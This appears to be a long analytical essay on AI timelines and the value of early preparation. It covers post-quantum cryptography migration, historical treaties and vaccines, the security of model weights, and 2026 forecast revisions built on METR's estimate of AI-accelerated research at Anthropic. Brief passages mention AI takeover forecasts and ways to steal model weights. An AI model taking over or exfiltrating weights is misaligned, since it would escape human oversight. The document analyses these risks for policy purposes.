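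AI governance is an example of how preparing early can work out. Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by the term when they met around 2016. By 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners, and many governments wanted their help. Building it didn't require knowing in 2016 that language models would become the leading kind of AI. But this is a favourable example, and essays like Ord's don't mention fields that achieved little.

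### The price of starting

Winter and Bullock try to keep the cost of preparation down by separating it from regulation. They want governments to hire experts, gather information and obtain flexible powers, but to avoid strict rules until the need is clear. They argue that this would hardly burden AI companies and that the main cost would be public money. They would accept "almost unlimited" spending because they think even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would be worth many times the cost.

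That conclusion needs an estimate of how much the spending would achieve. If having a ten-year programme ready in time would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the catastrophe would cost a year of the world's output, about $100 trillion, then with a ten-year median forecast, starting now instead of in three years is worth about $94 billion. If the programme would cut the chance by only a hundredth of a point, starting now is worth less than $1 billion. Either sum would pay for many government experts, but pandemic prevention and other neglected work compete for the same money. The value would be negative if the programme made matters worse, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that for many AI policies even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

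Restricting AI is a much harder and riskier way to prepare than other measures. Kapoor and Narayanan note that containing nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers depend on enriched uranium, which is scarce. AI has no equally scarce ingredient, and they think rivals could match the leading models within months. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Winter and Bullock think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

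A sceptic could still worry that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone proposing strong controls to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would ban openly available models or require approval for every release. But they also think governments that fail to invest in resilience will later feel forced into drastic and less effective measures. Winter and Bullock reach nearly the same conclusion, though they think AI could be much more transformative than Kapoor and Narayanan do. People who fear heavy-handed control of AI therefore have their own reason to want some early preparation.

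### False alarms

Gary Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI have already done serious harm. He says people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers free publicity by insisting that language models were about to change the world. Investors made the companies rich, and the White House came to see the technology as critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this helps explain why Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Dario Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Marcus also thinks the warnings distracted from cybercrime, misinformation and faked pornography.

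It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. ChatGPT attracted users and investors mainly because people could try it, and the heads of AI companies themselves promised early AGI. But the warnings could plausibly have contributed, because telling a government that a technology will decide the balance of power gives it a reason to get the technology first as well as a reason to regulate it. A ten-year forecast carries less of this risk than a two-year one because it gives officials less reason to think the race is nearly over.

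Forecasters lose credibility when they get dates wrong. Marcus fears that the public will have stopped listening by the time AGI comes, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* describes the reaction to Kokotajlo's statement that his group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published *AI 2027*, and had since lengthened further. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied, "bro what." The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote in December that "timelines keep expanding". Ord expects more reactions like these during 2027, because many people heard about the scenario and many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction.

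Even accurate warnings of unlikely events usually look like false alarms. Ord imagines a mayor who is told of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. If the figure is right, the volcano will not erupt four times out of five. After three such warnings in separate years, there is about an even chance that it has not erupted, and the mayor who paid for three evacuation plans may well lose the next election. Successful preparation can also look like a false alarm, as it did after programmers fixed the "millennium bug" in time for the year 2000.

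Repeated misses should still lower confidence in the forecaster and the method. But a missed date refutes a forecast only if the forecast gave that date a high probability. Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 forecast of 5 to 20 years, for example, runs until 2043. People who give such a range from the start have less to explain when an early year passes without the predicted event, although they also get less attention.

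### Planning for a range of dates

Ord argues in Forethought for planning across a wide range of dates, and he begins with the disagreement among experts. Well-informed people from several fields still differ by decades, and most of them give wide ranges. Anyone who adopts a narrow range must assume nearly all the others are wrong. He therefore wants people to stop choosing between short and long timelines and ask what they should do if both remain possible.

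He warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever date suits them because experts consider it credible. The mayor would make this mistake by ignoring the volcano because it probably won't erupt. The second is to wait for experts to agree.

Because the world would be least prepared for an early arrival, Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should put more effort into that possibility than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone from guarding against an early arrival to planning as if it will happen, neglecting work that would be useful only if AI took longer.

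His own career is an example. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he feared that AGI might come too soon for it to matter. After it proved influential, he assumed there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore reduces a book's expected value by only about a fifth.

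The same reasoning gives a rough test for slower projects. Ord's median is 2038, twelve years after he wrote. On the constant-chance formula, a ten-year project then has a 56% chance of producing results before transformative AI arrives, so it has to be about 1.8 times as valuable as one that produces results immediately. Many people's best option is several times better than their second best, so quite a few long projects would pass. But relatively few people work on AI safety and governance now, so an extra person probably achieves more today than they would after the field had grown. Taking both effects into account, Ord guesses that when the option that looks best before timing is considered takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time.

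Long projects also have to work in a world that is hard to predict. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections. Some of today's leading AI companies may have failed, and unemployment could have changed what voters want. American export controls on advanced chips may have backfired, since China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. Ord says officials knew of this danger when they drafted the controls, but had shorter timelines in mind. He would put less effort into plans that depend on who holds power today, and be slower to dismiss ideas just because they are politically impossible now.

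A society can do quick and slow work at the same time, though an individual usually has to choose, because the people who can secure a hospital's computers this year are mostly not the people who would spend a decade building a research field or negotiating a treaty. If the median is ten years, a three-year delay lowers the chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives by 16 percentage points for the two-year measure and nine for the ten-year programme, so neither is a good candidate for waiting.

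## How long comparable preparations have taken

Ten years is too short for some preparations and more than enough for others, judging by how long governments and companies have taken to prepare for earlier dangers. Replacing the cryptography that protects the internet is one of the slower cases, and it suddenly became urgent in December 2026 because of discoveries made with AI.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

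Banks, websites and messaging services use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and check digital signatures. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curves, are safe only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on replacements 21 years later and invited proposals in 2016. Cryptographers assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries, according to NIST (2024). The agency chose four in 2022 and published the first three final standards in August 2024.

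The contest was slow partly because cryptographers trust an algorithm only after many people have tried and failed to break it. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* argued that NIST should have picked the most promising candidates sooner, since deploying new standards everywhere can take another 20 years. But a quicker contest might have chosen Rainbow or SIKE, two candidates that reached the later rounds and then failed in 2022. One researcher broke Rainbow with a laptop over a weekend, and two others broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core.

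NIST plans to remove the vulnerable algorithms from its standards by 2035, with high-risk systems switching much earlier. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. Old hardware is one of the main obstacles. Encryption Consulting, a company that advises on such changes, notes that replacing embedded systems and specialised security devices routinely takes years.

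Information that must stay secret for a long time needs an even earlier start, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a rule. If information must stay secret for x years, the switch takes y years, and the old cryptography will hold for another z years, the switch is already too late when

x + y > z

A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs five years to switch encryption methods should start 25 years before anyone can break its current one. Digital signatures are less urgent, because nobody can use a method discovered in 2035 to impersonate someone in 2030. That may be why the order gives agencies an extra year for them.

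### What the December announcement said

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the switch immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

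The companies named no algorithm and published no method. They described the weaknesses as mathematical, which could mean anything from an attack that needs slightly less computation than expected to one that works in practice. They also said that the public faced no immediate threat and that NIST's new standards were unaffected. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

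AI research apparently did not break RSA-2048, a form of RSA used in online finance. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (bloomingbit, 2026) attributes this to a Financial Times report that cited two people familiar with the matter. The NSA also suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), which would be odd advice if RSA had been broken. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, sounded more worried after a briefing. He wrote "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026), presumably meaning that all such systems need replacing.

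Anthropic had published other cryptographic results in 2026, which are easy to confuse with this one. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On November 30, the company published a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's three final standards. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for present systems but lowered its long-term confidence in them as a basis for cryptography. NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

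Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch to the new standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, so much of the wait they had planned was a matter of priorities. But they could speed up only because the standards already existed. If NIST had invited proposals in 2022 and taken just as long to finalize the standards, they would not have been ready until 2030.

Two software companies can also change their systems more easily than a power company with old equipment across a whole country. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, which people with automatic updates get without doing anything. Even so, Britain kept its end-of-2030 target for its highest-priority systems.

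The effort began as preparation for quantum computers. Because the new standards rely on different mathematics, they also avoid the weaknesses found using AI, a danger few people had planned for. Whitehouse said that organisations could no longer excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers "may never turn up".

### Treaties, laws and vaccines

The table compares the switch with four other preparations. Each runs from a first concrete step, such as a formal proposal, to the point where it works. A law or treaty counts as working when it takes effect, and a technology when a large share of its intended users have it. The last column gives the chance that a preparation of that length, started today, would finish before transformative AI arrives. It uses the earlier constant-chance formula with a median forecast of ten years.

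| Preparation | Started | Agreed | Working | Years | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccines | January 2020 | December 2020 | End of 2021 | 2 | 87% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | December 2023 | August 2026 | 5.3 | 69% |
| Montreal Protocol | January 1982 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 7 | 62% |
| Post-quantum switch, Anthropic and OpenAI | 2016 | 2024 | First half of 2027 (planned) | 10.5 | 48% |
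| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 | 45% |
| Post-quantum switch, US government | 2016 | 2024 | 2030 to 2035 (planned) | 14 to 19 | 38% to 27% |

A decade was enough for the first three of the six, so ten years is not always too short. The other three timetables run longer than a decade, including the two companies' emergency timetable.

The EU AI Act took five years, partly because AI changed while it was being negotiated. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later. The European Parliament added rules for such models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on them that December, after France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding requirements. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for model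 makers applied a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines in August 2026. About half of the five years came after the December 2023 deal, and much of that was time the Act gave companies and officials to prepare.

If AI time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 500-fold in the 63 months between the Commission's proposal of the AI Act and its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Starting early still helped, even though the first draft didn't cover general-purpose models, which became the most important kind of AI. Legislators could add them to a bill they were already negotiating, so the EU could enforce rules on them about three years after Parliament proposed those rules.

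Rivalry between the superpowers determined how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to negotiate. Ireland proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, but the Soviet Union would not accept American plans to share control of such weapons with NATO allies, including West Germany. The two governments largely settled this dispute by the end of 1966 and presented identical drafts in August 1967. By then France and China had tested their first bombs. Neither joined the treaty until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have, so the treaty was at best partly working in 1970.

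### Alignment and the security of model weights

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence alignment means getting AI that is much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then have many copies of it work on aligning stronger systems.

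The team published a promising experiment that December. To imitate people supervising a superintelligence more capable than themselves, the researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor, but the method worked less well on other tasks.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year effort. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. This shows how easily a company can abandon a long preparation, but it is poor evidence about how long alignment takes. OpenAI had said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so the four-year target was probably based more on that forecast than on an estimate of the work.

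Protecting AI models from theft is a better-understood problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security. A company at the fifth level could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

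Nevo and colleagues concluded that no company could reach the fifth level with the tools then available. Doing so would require completely isolated networks and new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it, and probably help from national security agencies. They urged companies to start early on the networks and hardware because both would take a long time to develop. Other steps, such as reducing the number of employees who can reach the weights, need little or no research. A company that learned in 2030 that a foreign government was after its latest model could take those steps within months, but it could not buy chips that had yet to be designed.

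### What made the fast cases fast

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. International talks began in 1982 and moved slowly until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Negotiating the Montreal Protocol took only nine months, from December 1986 to September 1987.

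When governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the ozone hole was already visible, although scientists had not yet settled what caused it. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which was much less than the problem required, then tightened the limits as the evidence and the substitutes improved. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and poorer countries followed by 2010.

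The Covid-19 vaccines were much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, less than eleven months later. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Companies manufactured the vaccines while still testing them, and governments paid for doses that might turn out to be useless. By the end of 2021, about half the world's population had received a full course.

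Those eleven months followed at least fifteen years of useful research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that it caused less inflammation. Work on related coronaviruses had shown which version of a viral protein to use. The harm from HIV was just as visible, but alarm and money were not enough when researchers were not close to understanding how to make a vaccine. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years, and more than forty years later there is still no approved HIV vaccine.

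Only some of the dangers from AI meet these conditions. Cyberattacks do visible damage, and defenders already know how to patch software and replace old cryptography, so an emergency could plausibly speed up that work a great deal. Nobody has a well-understood remedy for a superintelligence that does not follow human intentions, and such a system might give little visible warning. Alignment therefore looks more like the search for an HIV vaccine than the response to Covid, though researchers disagree about how much progress they have made.

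### Choosing the cases

The same case can suggest that a decade is enough or too little, depending on the start date. The Montreal Protocol came into force 15 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, but two years after its final negotiations began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 11 years become 24 if the count starts with the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

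People also remember successful treaties more than stalled or failed ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and was still not in force thirty years later. In 1995, governments began negotiating a way to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Neither effort has a completion date to put in the table, and leaving them out makes preparation look quicker than it is.

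Other biases work in the opposite direction, making preparation look slower than it has to be. Quick software fixes rarely get written histories, and organisations often use all the time a deadline allows. Government dates for post-quantum cryptography show when officials asked agencies to finish, but agencies might be able to finish much sooner if they had to. Six timetables chosen this way can't give a meaningful average, so they are more useful for finding out which stages took longest and whether anything could have shortened them.

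### Emergencies and help from AI

Emergencies mostly shorten the stages in which people wait for money, permission or attention. The vaccine makers could pay for the next trial before the last one finished, and Anthropic and OpenAI suddenly gave priority to a postponed job. Research and replacing equipment are harder to speed up. People also can't respond to an emergency until it begins, and countries had reported about 1.5 million Covid deaths by the time Britain approved the first vaccine. Relying on an emergency response is acceptable as a general plan only for dangers that people can recover from.

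AI could shorten some stages of preparation that emergencies can't. In August 2026, AI companies and others signed an open letter on cyber defence saying that AI was already helping defenders "fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). AI should also speed up the switch to new cryptography, because much of that work is finding and rewriting old code.

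How much time this saves depends on the share of the work that AI can do. If a preparation takes L years and AI does a share s of it k times as fast, the new length is

L × (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does half of a ten-year programme ten times as fast, the programme still takes five and a half years, and it would take five even if AI did that half instantly. Faster design could have saved very little time on the Covid vaccines. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within two days of the genome's publication, then needed eleven months to test it, manufacture it and get it approved in the United States. Better AI might have helped with parts of that work, but volunteers still had to receive the doses and researchers had to wait to see who fell ill.

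The same AI also makes some dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses early enough to warn the US government, but they acknowledged that others besides American companies are doing such research. If AI speeds up both the threat and the technical defence, treaties and physical replacements will fall further behind, because governments and factories still limit how fast they can happen.

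## 2026: forecasts shorten again and earlier ones are scored

The AI Futures Project, which had pushed its dates back in 2025, brought them forward three times in 2026. By November, all of its forecasters thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In the spring, a large panel of experts had given a median date of 2050 for AGI. By the autumn, enough results were in to check many forecasts from 2024 and 2025, and most had predicted slower progress than occurred.

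### Coding agents and the revisions of April and August

When Andrej Karpathy gave his ten-year forecast in October 2025, he had just written a small chatbot program almost entirely by hand, because he found coding agents more trouble than they were worth. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December, but he did not give a new date for AGI. His low opinion of coding agents, the part of his case that could be tested soonest, had changed within about two months. Still, an agent that writes most of the code while an expert corrects it is not the employee he had described.

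The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, also shortened its forecasts mainly because of better coding agents. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months, instead of the 5.5 he had assumed before. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one.

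Shortening the doubling time moves the forecast more than lowering the required task length. In April the best 80% horizon was about an hour and a half, 12 doublings short of three-year tasks, so taking a month and a half off each doubling brings the date forward by 18 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by another six months.

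Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, so in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that avoids the question. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is u now, full automation requires U, and u − 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

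D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The table shows the wait for other values of the present uplift and the doubling time.

| Present uplift | Doubling every 5 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
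| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The top row uses the higher end of a METR study's results, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The bottom row uses the average answer from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from staff surveys. Kokotajlo reasoned that even if employees exaggerate, the growth in their answers is informative unless they have begun to exaggerate more. METR (2026) had a lower opinion of such surveys. In May it reviewed one that Anthropic had used as evidence of safety and found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing reply as a "no".

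The August medians for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The authors described their timelines as only slightly shorter than before, and said they felt somewhat more confident because their modelling and evidence had improved. They also found it somewhat encouraging that the different methods gave similar dates.

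### METR's report on Anthropic

In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR then investigated the question at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work but did not pay them.

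The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, but it applies only to well-specified tasks.

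Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, a large model that Anthropic announced in April, with no other change in the rate of progress. Only the unreleased models rule that out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fit the data well. Anthropic has attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research. If so, part of the apparent doubling happened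 once and need not continue.

METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

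Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted evidence, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. They have to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80% figure and its finding that no bottleneck was in sight. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR about how to combine it. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

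The estimate is also relevant to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the report, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

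### From a doubling to a superhuman researcher in 2027

On the same day, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to make a forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They inferred that AI's own contribution makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This figure follows if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. By the same method, METR's low figure of 1.3 would give 1.2 and its high figure of 3, 2.4.

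Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given under a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate was too high. For someone who fully trusted the model, METR's findings would have had to be 24 times as likely under an acceleration of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one to make the two equally likely. METR's range was 1.3 to 3, so it is hard to believe the evidence was that strong. Lifland and colleagues decided that the model was wrong. That is reasonable, since its central date had moved by several years the last time they rebuilt it, but they could not say with any confidence what was wrong with it.

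They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to study, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
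| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can keep accelerating progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

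The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several rely on about a year of data from one company, Anthropic, and two use its employees' reports of their own productivity. If Anthropic's scores overstate its progress, or its employees overstate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The forecasters got the February date by running their old model many times with different settings and keeping only the runs in which AI-driven acceleration in November 2026 matched the estimate. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, under 4% of runs had reached 1.7, so the result depends on extreme runs of a model that had just failed. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

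Before this, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now every author thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

### Objections to the November forecast

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) explains why he became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because the extra work still needs computing power for experiments. In one model, researchers have to work about seven times as fast to make overall progress 1.6 times as fast.

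Employees did report gains of that size. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's internal chat, the reported speedup reached twelvefold in October. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of the computing power it uses for experiments, than give up its best AI. He doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. That implies AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, which speeds up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

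The comparison understates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest models and GPT-5.2, not between AI and no AI. The companies may also differ. But only a large difference would explain the gap between 1.3 and 7, and people who remember their most productive afternoons with an AI probably overestimate its effect on their work as a whole.

Tadepalli's other candidate is computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental computation. If experimental computation grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make progress about 1.24 times as fast, whereas METR's 80% guess leaves a factor of only 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for everything apart from AI. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its experimental computation grew that much, but a company whose researchers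 become more productive has a good reason to buy more. In that case AI would still be an indirect cause, though the acceleration would depend on Anthropic continuing to pay for the extra computation.

Tadepalli also argues that automating AI research and matching experts at everything are separate achievements. An AI may need years of data from medicine, management or law that AI research alone cannot produce. METR studied progress on well-specified tasks at an AI company, so its findings are barely relevant to this argument.

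In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), whose simple model is in the table, says his views have shifted strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He thinks the near-doubling refutes the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck, since researchers' effective labour grew much faster than computation and progress still sped up. A bottleneck could still appear later, and some new algorithms may work only at larger scales. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is.

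Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, by different amounts. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said it would be surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 gave 2032 as the even-odds date for AI that learns any white-collar job, now expected superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months.

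Mowshowitz found some of these changes odd, because AI companies had been reporting much the same about their own research for months. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. People had discounted the companies' statements because companies profit from them. METR's report was harder to dismiss, although it relied on data and staff from the same company.

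### The expert panel's median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before METR's work at Anthropic and the year's largest results in mathematics. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, their median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

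Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is therefore roughly in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because the figures are medians of separate answers. The summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the 20% chance the experts gave to AGI not arriving this century.

Panelists were forecasting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, so one who expected the technology in 2040 might have added several years for arguments about whether it counted. The definition also covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so it isn't met until AI can do the last of them. If AI could do 95 of 100 such occupations by 2032 and the last five only in 2050, the right answer would be 2050. In one respect the test is easier than it looks, because AI only has to beat professionals' 2025 performance,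 however much they improve afterwards.

A footnote to the institute's summary describes the milestone differently, as the first year when a commercial AI outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the very best but no longer requires the AI to meet it in every occupation, so an AI could meet either version years before the other.

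The panel's first survey, in 2025, had drawn criticism for a similar reason. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. Readers could easily mistake the answers for probabilities, and the institute's own summary encouraged this. But a panelist who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". Critics also objected that the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, which left no option that fit anyone who expected almost none.

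The panelists' other answers suggest that their headline date of 2050 is late partly because the panel defined AGI strictly. They also rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above. They apparently thought AI was more likely to match or exceed agriculture in importance by 2040 than to meet the panel's definition of AGI by 2039. The panel's timeline is a good deal shorter than its headline date if transformative AI is defined by comparison with the agricultural revolution.

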